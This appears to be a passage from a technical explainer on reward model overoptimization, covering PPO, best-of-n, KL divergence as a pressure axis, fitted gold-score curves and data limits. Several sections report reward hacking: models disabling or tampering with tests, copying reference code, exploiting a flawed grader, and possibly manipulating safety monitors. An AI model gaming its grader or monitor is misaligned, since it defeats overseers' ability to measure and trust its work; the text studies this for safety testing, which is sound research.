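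2. A second network, the value function, estimates the score to expect from what the policy has written so far. The amount by which an output beats or misses this expectation determines its *advantage*.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely. It stops rewarding changes to a token's probability beyond a set limit, often 20 percent, so that one batch can't change the policy too much.
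4. The adjusted policy writes the next batch.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, each main run used 1 million outputs in batches of 256 or 512, which makes about 2,000 to 4,000 rounds of this loop. Each round starts from the policy the previous round produced, so small changes can compound into behavior the original model rarely showed.

The developer can turn a training run into a pressure test by saving copies of the policy at intervals and measuring both scores on fresh outputs from each copy. The developer can estimate the KL divergence, which no longer follows from a formula, by averaging ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over outputs from the trained policy.

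The alternative is several runs with different penalties. Three runs in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* shared a starting policy and a reward model. The policy ended 3.8 nats from its starting point with a penalty coefficient of 0.10, 9.4 nats away with 0.07, and 19.0 nats away with 0.05. Best-of-n would need nearly 500 million outputs per prompt to move as far as the last run. Halving the coefficient produced five times the divergence, so evenly spaced coefficients would have left large gaps in the curve.

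Saving copies of the policy during one run takes less compute than training separate runs with different penalties, and it may give much the same information. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty, which acted like stopping the run early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

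### Behaviors too rare to sample

If the original model produces some behavior with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among n outputs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Probability per output | n = 64 | n = 1,000 | n = 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 10% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 1% | 45% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.006% | 0.1% | 6% |

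A behavior that occurs once in a million outputs will appear in only 0.1 percent of samples of 1,000, even if the proxy gives it the highest possible score. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the chance that a behavior appears among n outputs as 1 − C(N−M, n)/C(N, n), where M of the N outputs in a pool show it. If the behavior is missing from the pool, M is zero and the estimate is zero for every n, so pooling doesn't help. Tilting the pool can't add the behavior either, although the ideal tilted policy would amplify it.

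A test with many prompts has a better chance of catching the behavior. The 128 pools of 8,192 outputs each contain about a million outputs, so a one-in-a-million behavior has a 65 percent chance of appearing at least once. But it would probably affect only one prompt and hardly change the average, so someone would have to read the top-ranked outputs individually to notice it.

Training can make such a behavior common, but the behavior has to occur first, because PPO can only reinforce outputs that the policy produces. A run with a million outputs has a 63 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million behavior at least once, even if its probability stays the same throughout. Suppose the behavior then earns a high score and each further round of training multiplies its odds by four. After ten rounds, it would grow from one in a million to about half of all outputs.

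Earlier rounds can also make the behavior easier to reach. For example, a coding model might edit the test file in one of every thousand attempts, and disable the tests in one of every thousand of those edits. It would then disable the tests about once in a million attempts. If training happens to make editing the test file routine, that rate rises to about once in a thousand before the model has ever been rewarded for disabling the tests.

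*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained to write fast code for graphics processors, gives another reason cheating spreads. When a task is too hard for the model, a cheating program may be the only one in its group to earn any reward, and the training method then reinforces it disproportionately. Some methods calculate an output's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. With 16 programs, each success has an advantage of 1 if eight succeed, but 3.9 if it is the only one. A smaller model in the paper's experiments often cheated by copying the reference program it was supposed to improve.

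*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader, which gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. The model never exploited this flaw in the evaluation before training, but did so in 49.8 percent of its responses afterward. Adding a KL penalty during training kept the rate at zero but also removed most of the accuracy gain. Accuracy rose from 38.0 to 40.7 percent with the penalty, compared with 45.4 percent without it. A developer who tested only the run with the penalty would have had no warning that the model could learn to exploit the grader under a weaker one.

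How often a model cheats before reinforcement learning doesn't reliably predict whether it will learn to cheat. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that they could solve honestly or pass by tampering with the puzzle or its tests. The proxy was whether the tests passed, and the gold measure was whether the arithmetic was right. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat.

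The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and trained them on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated. These models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, but several were exploiting the tests within 100 steps. One 7-billion-parameter model eventually cheated on 96 percent of problems when it always chose its most likely next word. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family had the same preparation, but its cheating rate stayed near zero.

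Training isn't an exhaustive search either. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that optimizing for a rare behavior can uncover cases too unlikely to matter in practice, and can miss others by searching in the wrong place or settling on a poor solution. Since only two of the eight unprepared models found the exploit, one training run that doesn't find it is weak evidence that another model, or a longer run, wouldn't.

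### What each method costs

| Method | Outputs needed | Model training | Limit on pressure | What can be reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | One pool of N per prompt | None | About ln N − 1 nats | The pool, for every n and every proxy |
| Exponential tilting | The same pool | None | ln N nats | The pool, for every strength and every proxy |
| PPO | A new batch for every update | Full training run | No fixed limit | Only the saved copies of the policy |

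For a single proxy, best-of-n and PPO may need a similar number of samples. The pools in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* contained just over a million outputs, about as many as one of the summarization runs. PPO also has to update the policy repeatedly, train a value function and keep several networks in memory. At high pressure, though, PPO needs less compute. OpenAI describes best-of-n as a brute-force approach that uses less KL divergence than reinforcement learning at low pressure but becomes computationally inefficient at large divergences.

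A pool is most useful for comparing several metrics. Testing a second proxy only requires scoring and sorting the existing outputs again. The gold scores remain valid because they depend on the outputs, not the proxy. With PPO, each proxy needs its own training run, and every saved copy of the policy writes new outputs that need new gold scores. If experts provide those scores, paying them can cost more than the computing. A sensible plan is to screen many metrics with one pool and reserve training runs for the few that keep tracking the gold measure, though best-of-n results may not carry over to training.

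### Choosing a measure of pressure

Developers usually put KL divergence on the curve's horizontal axis because it applies to any optimization method and doesn't depend on the proxy's scale. It gives smooth trends for a fixed method but can be badly misleading when used to compare methods, which Gao and colleagues advise against.

One problem with using KL divergence to measure pressure is that a policy can move a long way without getting better or worse. Suppose training leads a model to begin every answer with a phrase it previously used 1 percent of the time, and the phrase affects neither the proxy nor the gold measure. This alone adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the KL divergence, as much as best-of-n at about n = 270. Reinforcement learning tends to move the policy further than best-of-n for the same gain in proxy score.

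The opposite problem is more worrying for safety. A policy can acquire a dangerous behavior while barely moving. If a behavior's probability rises from p to q and the model otherwise stays the same, the divergence is

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For a one-in-a-million behavior, this comes to 0.08 nats if the behavior occurs 1 percent of the time after optimization, 1.1 nats if it occurs 10 percent of the time, and 6.2 nats if it occurs half the time. Best-of-n at n = 1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats but would produce the behavior at most 0.1 percent of the time. Two policies with nearly the same divergence can therefore differ greatly in how often they do something harmful.

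Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved an extreme version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider proxies whose errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. For such a proxy, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost zero KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful than it. These policies occasionally produce an output with an enormous score and otherwise behave normally.

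The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined didn't appear to have this flaw. When they searched one of them for high-scoring text, the best result was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13 nats and raised the average score by only 0.03. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't exclude worse errors elsewhere. A proxy with bounded scores, such as a probability between 0 and 1, rules out the extreme case.

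The direction of the KL divergence also affects its value. The standard version averages over the optimized policy's outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n for best-of-n when averaging over the original policy's outputs instead. At n = 1,000, that bound is 992 nats, compared with 5.9 for the standard version.

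The proxy score, which is the quantity being optimized, is another possible axis. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike when plotted against it, though not identical. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that people judged policies from the two methods to be about equally good when their average reward was the same. The proxy score is also easy to monitor throughout a training run. But scores from different reward models aren't comparable, and a bounded score may stop rising while the policy continues to change.

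Converting scores to ranks makes different proxies comparable. A developer can report how often the proxy scores an optimized output above a random output from the original model. Beirami and colleagues show that this win rate is at most n/(n+1) for best-of-n. It barely changes at high pressure, where increasing n from 1,000 to 60,000 raises it only from 99.9 to 99.998 percent.

Training steps are the easiest measure of pressure to count, but they are the hardest to compare because the effect of one step depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the penalty. Best-of-n has no steps at all. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps without a penalty, and leveled off with a strong one. Doubling the number of steps could therefore quadruple the divergence or leave it almost unchanged.

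KL divergence, proxy score and training steps are all worth recording for every policy tested, because each can hide a different problem when used as the axis. Within one method, plotting the gold score against KL divergence usually gives the cleanest curve. For comparing best-of-n with training, the proxy score is a better axis than KL divergence, provided both methods use exactly the same proxy and prompts.

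## The curve of gold score against pressure

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured gold scores at enough levels of pressure to fit equations to them, and much of the later work on overoptimization uses their axes and formulas. A developer can use such an equation to estimate where the gold score will peak, using only measurements taken at lower pressure.

### The 2022 experiment

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters on answers written by people, then used them to answer prompts from a broad range of language tasks. In place of people, a 6-billion-parameter gold model labeled the training data for proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers optimized against each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with PPO.

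To make the scores comparable, they shifted each reward model's scores so that the unoptimized policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means the average answer has improved by half a standard deviation.

With both methods, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because these models did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's preferences and did not fit the trends. The formulas therefore apply only to proxies that have learned something about the gold measure.

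The horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural choice because it makes improvement proportional to d in a simple case. If scores follow a normal distribution and optimization shifts the whole distribution up by m standard deviations, the KL divergence is m²/2, so m = √2 · d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that when gold scores are normally distributed, no policy can exceed this slope of √2 (about 1.41), even with a perfect proxy.

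### The fitted formulas and their peaks

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning as

R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimization method. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope and β determines how quickly the curve bends downward.

The gold score peaks where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, which gives

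d* = α/2β and R(d*) = α²/4β.

The gold score returns to its starting value at d = α/β, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL divergence.

For example, if α = 0.6 and β = 0.12, the gold score peaks at 0.75 when d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. By the KL formula for best-of-n, this corresponds to an n of about 1,400.

| n | d | Gold score when α = 0.6 and β = 0.12 |
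|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.71 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.73 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.70 |
| 1 million | 3.58 | 0.61 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Any n from 100 to 60,000 gives at least about 93 percent of the best gold score, so a developer doesn't have to find the peak exactly. But the flatness also makes the decline hard to detect. Between n = 1,400 and n = 60,000, the gold score falls by only 0.05 standard deviations. If the scores are independent and still have a standard deviation of about 1, distinguishing this drop from chance takes roughly 2,800 gold scores at each n.

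*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced the 2022 curves with openly available models. The decline in gold score under best-of-n was difficult to observe at the pressure available, so the proxies were trained on data with 25 percent label noise to make it visible.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β ln d, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R(d*) = β · d*.

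The gold score returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times its KL divergence. Because of the exponential, the location of the peak is very sensitive to the constants. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the peak is at 7.4 nats and has a height of 0.82. If β is 0.25 instead, it is at 16.4 nats and has a height of 1.01. Lowering β by a sixth more than doubles the KL divergence at the peak, whereas in the best-of-n formula it would add only 44 percent. A developer who estimates β from the early part of a training run can therefore expect a wide margin of error on when the gold score will peak, and a narrower one on how high it will get.

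Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different forms. They say the logarithmic one probably fails near the origin, where its slope becomes infinite. Replacing ln d with ln(1 + d) fixes this but made substantially worse predictions of the later part of the curve. Replacing ln d with a power of d adds a third constant, and the best fits had small powers, which give nearly the same curve as the logarithm.

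The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then raised n to 60,000, or about 10 nats, the curve they had fitted to the earlier data predicted the new gold scores well. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The researchers fitted its constants to the low-pressure part of each curve and compared the result with the rest, but they had already seen the full curves when they chose the formula.

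They had less success with the proxy scores. These look almost linear in d, but a straight line fits them poorly, and extrapolations from low pressure came out too low. The formula gives the value of d at the gold peak, but a developer who wants to stop training at the corresponding proxy score has to measure that score.

### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, the gold score peaks higher and at greater pressure. For best-of-n, α and β both change roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fits proxies of every size, while β falls as the proxy grows. A developer could therefore test several small proxies and extrapolate to a large one. Training the proxy on more comparisons also improved gold scores, but the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data.

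More recent models show a similar benefit from larger proxies. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories. Each proxy was a language model that read two stories and chose the better one, and the gold measure was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes on stories. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, increasing the proxy from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters clearly raised the gold score, even after the proxy was larger than the policy. The trend was less regular for proxies that reasoned before choosing, and the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

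Policy size mattered little in the 2022 experiment. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. But the two policies had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, and their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues had expected that the larger policy might exploit the proxy's errors sooner.

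They compared only two policy sizes, though, and Raychev and colleagues sometimes saw larger policies peak much earlier. With a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before its verdict, the gold score peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, which lasted about 460 steps. With a proxy of the same size that gave its verdict immediately, the 8-billion-parameter policy didn't peak until step 450. These results don't strictly contradict the earlier ones, because policies that peak at the same KL divergence can reach it after different numbers of steps. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a larger policy will follow the same curve as a small one.

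In the 2022 experiment, a KL penalty acted like stopping the run early. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. PPO's own limit on how much one batch can change the policy seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues don't know why.

If a penalty acts like early stopping, weakening it should raise the gold score until the policy reaches the peak. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with a proxy that returned its result immediately, and the weakest penalty produced the highest gold score. These runs may have ended before the gold score could decline.

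The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of the benefit of replacing the proxy during training. Suppose training has k stages, and before each one the developer collects fresh comparisons and trains a new proxy. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage covers a distance of d/k, and the total gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

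The predicted gain over a single frozen proxy is βd ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the stages are too short. The constants could also differ between proxies, so it would be wise to repeat the pressure test for each one.

### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

Under reinforcement learning, the gold score improves and then declines at much larger KL divergences than under best-of-n. A best-of-n curve that peaks at 6 nats therefore doesn't mean that reinforcement learning should stop at 6 nats.

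Some differences between reinforcement learning and best-of-n remained when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score. A developer who used the best-of-n curve to forecast reinforcement learning would have overestimated the gold score early in training and underestimated its peak.

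### Why the gold score rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues connect the constant α with random noise in the proxy, and β mostly with failures on unfamiliar outputs. They use a classification of Goodhart effects by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant to distinguish these kinds of proxy error.

To model the noise, suppose the proxy score is X + Z, where X is the gold score and Z is an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If outputs have proxy scores that are higher than average by some amount, their gold scores are higher by a fixed fraction of it:

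gold gain = proxy gain · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This fraction is the slope of the best linear prediction of X from X + Z, which is Cov(X, X + Z) / Var(X + Z). The covariance equals Var(X) because Z is independent of X. When X and Z are normally distributed, the linear prediction also equals the average of X at every proxy score.

If the error varies as much as the gold score, half of any increase in the proxy score is real improvement and the other half is error. Best-of-n would then raise the proxy score by 2.2 gold standard deviations at n = 10 and by 4.6 at n = 1,000, while the gold score would rise by 1.1 and 2.3. The gold score never declines, because the fraction that is real improvement is positive and stays the same however high the proxy score gets. Outputs with exceptional proxy scores tend to have both favorable errors and high quality.

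Kwa and colleagues extended this analysis to other distributions. If the error is independent and has sufficiently light tails, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, and quality has no upper limit, the gold score can keep rising indefinitely. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from enormous errors. As a developer raises the minimum proxy score for keeping an output, the average gold score of the kept outputs eventually falls back to where it started.

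When outputs are selected by a threshold on the proxy score, independent errors can make the gold score peak and then fall, but not below its starting value. A good output and a bad one are equally likely to receive any given error, so the good one always has at least as high a chance of passing the threshold. The same argument applies to best-of-n and exponential tilting, which also favor higher proxy scores. If either method lowers the gold score below its starting value, the proxy's errors must depend on the quality of the output.

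Such a dependence can arise when optimization produces outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, such as answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues expect such failures to cause most of the decline. On this view, β falls as the proxy grows because larger reward models remain accurate on a wider range of outputs. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to noise. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality. Gao and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but the 2022 experiment didn't measure the two kinds of error separately, so it can't confirm how much each contributes.

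A proxy may also reward a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If informative answers tend to be long, the proxy may learn to reward length, and selection will then favor long answers even when they are no more informative. This would look much like noise on the curve.

The formulas don't cover policies that actively manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models weren't capable enough to do this, and they warn that the trends may not hold for models that are. This is a serious limitation for tests of safety monitors. A policy might gain nothing from manipulating a monitor until it has learned how the monitor works, and testers couldn't predict that from a smooth curve at low pressure.

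### Methods without a separate reward model

Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on human comparisons without first training a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which uses the formula for exponential tilting in reverse. If π is the ideal policy for a reward r, then

r(y) = (1/λ) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant.

Any policy implies a reward for each output, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so DPO can adjust the policy directly until the implied rewards match people's choices.

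Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that direct alignment algorithms overoptimize too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven penalty strengths. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

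For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as weaker penalties let the policy move further from its starting point. Runs with weak penalties did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The model had not seen any of the data twice by then, so the decline probably didn't come from memorizing repeated examples. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but didn't eliminate the decline.

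The formula d(α − β ln d) fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the first formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but they aren't enough to show which formula a developer should use to extrapolate.

Small policies did worst. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and its gold score began to fall almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model's score fell little or not at all with IPO. Policy size had only a weak effect in the 2022 experiment, but a direct alignment policy also supplies its own implied reward, so making the policy larger also makes the proxy larger.

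Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that the comparisons don't cover. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each answer preferred once. DPO fits these data best if it treats those two answers equally. A policy that gives each of them half the time does this, but so does a policy that always gives the third answer, which nobody has rated. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible answers. In a small simulated task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to answers that weren't in the data.

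Within a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implied reward's accuracy in predicting people's choices was clearly related to the win rate. Because these usual training statistics are of little use for detecting the decline, a developer using one of these methods needs a gold measure to notice it.

### Other shapes

Some gold scores rise and then fall as pressure increases, but *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also describes gold scores that rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

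For best-of-n, the shape depends on how gold scores vary along the proxy's ranking. Let g(u) be the average gold score of outputs at rank u, where 0 is the worst rank and 1 is the best. The winner's average gold score is the integral of g(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹. Integrating by parts and differentiating with respect to n gives its rate of change:

∫₀¹ g′(u) · uⁿ · ln(1/u) du.

The factor uⁿ · ln(1/u) determines how much each part of the ranking matters. It is largest at u = 0.37 when n = 1, and at u = 0.99 when n = 100. The gold score therefore rises at low pressure if higher-ranked outputs are better across most of the ranking, but at high pressure it rises only if this is also true among the very highest-ranked outputs.

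| Shape | g(u) | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | u | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Rise, then fall | 34·u¹²(1 − u) | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Immediate fall | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Fall, then rise | 1 − 34·u¹²(1 − u) | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The example that rises and then falls comes from Khalaf and colleagues, and its peak is at n = 12 and 13.

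A steady rise doesn't require a perfect proxy. Neither a constant error nor normally distributed independent noise causes a decline.

The gold score might fall immediately if the policy already does everything that the proxy is right to reward. For example, if a model is never rude, a politeness score may have nothing left to reward except evasive answers. Khalaf and colleagues note that when a proxy conflicts with the gold measure at every level of pressure, the best choice is not to optimize at all.

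The gold score could fall and then rise if the proxy ranks polished wrong answers above ordinary answers, and excellent answers above both. In the table's example, a developer who stopped at n = 10 would reject a metric that works very well at n = 1,000.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the average gold score can change direction at most once if the gold measure is bounded and non-negative. This is true if g changes direction at most once, but not in general. Take g(u) = 0.2 + u − 1.5u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, which is bounded and positive. The average gold score rises from 0.57 at n = 1 to 0.64 at n = 2, falls to 0.26 at n = 40, and rises again to 0.62 at n = 1,000. Their algorithm chooses n by finding a point where the rate of change is zero, so for this proxy it could return the lowest point of the curve instead of a peak.

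A fitted formula can also show a peak that doesn't exist. Suppose the gold score equals the proxy rank, so that the proxy is perfect and optimization can never do harm. The gold score levels off as it approaches 1. If a developer fits d(α − βd) to the improvements measured at n = 10 and n = 100, the fitted curve peaks at about n = 150 and predicts an average gold score of 0.83 at n = 60,000, when the true value is almost exactly 1. Many safety metrics have a maximum score, so a flattening curve isn't enough evidence that the gold score will fall. The developer has to measure the gold score at higher pressure to find out whether it falls or levels off.

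## How much pressure a metric's training data can support

A proxy trained on 300,000 comparisons should withstand more optimization than one trained on 600. Gao and colleagues saw that more data helped but found no simple rule for how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one. If the training data contain M comparisons and the developer lets the policy move at most K nats from its starting point, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller. Raising K beyond about ln M therefore adds little to the achievable gain.

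### A model of choosing from limited data

The rule comes from a simplified model in which the gold scores of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a given prompt, each answer has probability p of being admissible, meaning that it is a candidate reply. The starting policy picks an admissible answer independently of the scores. An annotator compares M pairs of answers, chosen independently of the scores and the prompt, and a new policy uses the results to choose better answers.

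The researchers prove that the new policy can't raise the average gold score by more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K limits the gain because raising the average score requires changing the policy. Under the starting policy, the chosen answer's score is a random draw from the normal distribution. The new policy has to make high scores more common, which increases its KL divergence from the starting policy. A standard inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

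The limit from M arises because the data cover few answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average no more than 2pM of them are admissible for the prompt. The policy has no information about answers outside the data, so choosing one of them yields only an average score. At best, it can pick the highest-scoring of the roughly 2pM admissible answers in the data. The highest of N independent normal scores exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 ln N) in expectation, so the limit depends on M only through its logarithm.

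A well-designed dataset can support a gain fairly close to the upper limit. If the annotator compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, this takes no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy can then draw up to eᴷ admissible answers from this group and return the highest-ranked one. When K and the number of ranked answers admissible for a prompt are large, the gain is at least about 71 percent of the upper limit. Random labeling errors don't change this conclusion, because each answer appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

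The researchers therefore advise developers to let K grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget applies less pressure than the data could support, while a larger one risks overoptimization. The theorem doesn't imply that risk, because the proxy in its proof is the best possible estimate of each gold score given the comparisons. With such a proxy, any policy's expected gold score equals its expected proxy score, so under more pressure the gold score levels off but can't fall. The theorem explains the ceiling on the gain, but the decline after the peak must come from errors that a real proxy makes and an ideal one wouldn't.

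### What ten times as much data buys

The table applies the upper limit to a case where one answer in a hundred is admissible.

| Comparisons | Useful KL budget (nats) | Best-of-n equivalent | Limit on the gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | n ≈ 56 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | n ≈ 550 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | n ≈ 5,400 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 9.9 | n ≈ 54,000 | 4.5 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons adds about ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the useful budget. With best-of-n, the developer can then draw about ten times as many outputs per prompt. The limit on the gain rises much more slowly, by 32 percent for the first tenfold increase in the table, 20 percent for the next and 14 percent for the last.

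The budget also depends on p, which nobody can observe directly. If only one answer in a thousand were admissible, 100,000 comparisons would support 5.3 nats instead of 7.6. A developer therefore can't use the rule to work out where the gold peak will be from the size of the dataset alone. After locating the peak for one dataset, though, they can use the rule to estimate how far a larger dataset would move it.

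### Testing the rule on trained proxies

To test the rule, the researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and split each set into 300 pairs. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to pick the better answer in each pair, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, using 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score reached at any level of pressure.

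For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) fit the peak gold score with an R² of 0.992. Curves based on √M and M fit much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. The researchers repeated the test with exponential tilting in place of best-of-n, and with noisy labels that disagreed with the exact ones in 33.6 percent of comparisons.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | R² of √(ln M), best-of-n | R² of √(ln M), tilting |
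|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

These results are good evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence that they follow √(ln M), because ln M fitted nearly as well. ln M had an R² of 0.990 for the smallest proxy with exact labels, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) with noisy labels. The advantage of √(ln M) was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The choice affects extrapolation. If gains follow ln M, each tenfold increase in data adds the same amount. If they follow √(ln M), going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds 87 percent of the gain from going from 600 to 6,000, and going from 60,000 to 600,000 adds 79 percent of that same gain.

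The fits also describe the height of the gold peak, not its location. Best-of-n stopped at n = 8,192, or 8 nats, so the advice to let K grow like ln M rests mostly on the theory. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so part of the improvement may come from greater variety. A developer who collects more comparisons on the same prompts might gain less.

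The model's assumptions are also unrealistic. If the scores of different answers were independent, proxies could learn nothing about answers to new prompts from comparisons on the training prompts, yet the trained proxies clearly generalized to them. The researchers treat p as a rough stand-in for this generalization. The model also assumes that gold scores are normally distributed, but they were skewed toward low scores for all four prompts the researchers checked. The rule still fitted well, which suggests that it doesn't depend much on normality.

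Very small datasets may be an exception. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once didn't raise it.

More importantly, the experiment didn't use human preferences or trained policies. A larger dataset averages out random label noise, but not a mistake that most annotators share.

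Reinforcement learning gets less improvement from each nat than best-of-n does. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest reward that any policy could reach at a given KL divergence, for one safety task and one summarization task. Best-of-n came close to this limit throughout. PPO and GRPO, a related training method, stayed well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. A budget of ln M nats might therefore stop reinforcement learning long before it had applied as much pressure as the data could support.

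### When uncovered outcomes are dangerous

In the model above, an answer that the data don't cover is as good on average as one from the starting policy, so choosing it wastes an opportunity but does no harm. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the much more pessimistic assumption that the agent understands its environment well and steers toward whatever outcome the proxy scores highest. A robot with an untrained neural network will probably fall over, while a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary score might radically rearrange the world to raise it. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between the performance of these two robots.

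They measure how much the proxy reveals about the true objective by the *mutual information* between the two, in bits. The label on a comparison carries at most one bit, so M labels can't provide more than M bits. Their theorem states that avoiding catastrophe requires at least

D / a

bits. Here a is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coin flips. One coin's probability of heads is the safety threshold, and the other's is roughly the value of optimizing an unrelated objective.

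For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and optimizing an unrelated objective yields a value of about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If no outcome can be reached with probability above one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, and therefore at least 2.3 million comparisons.

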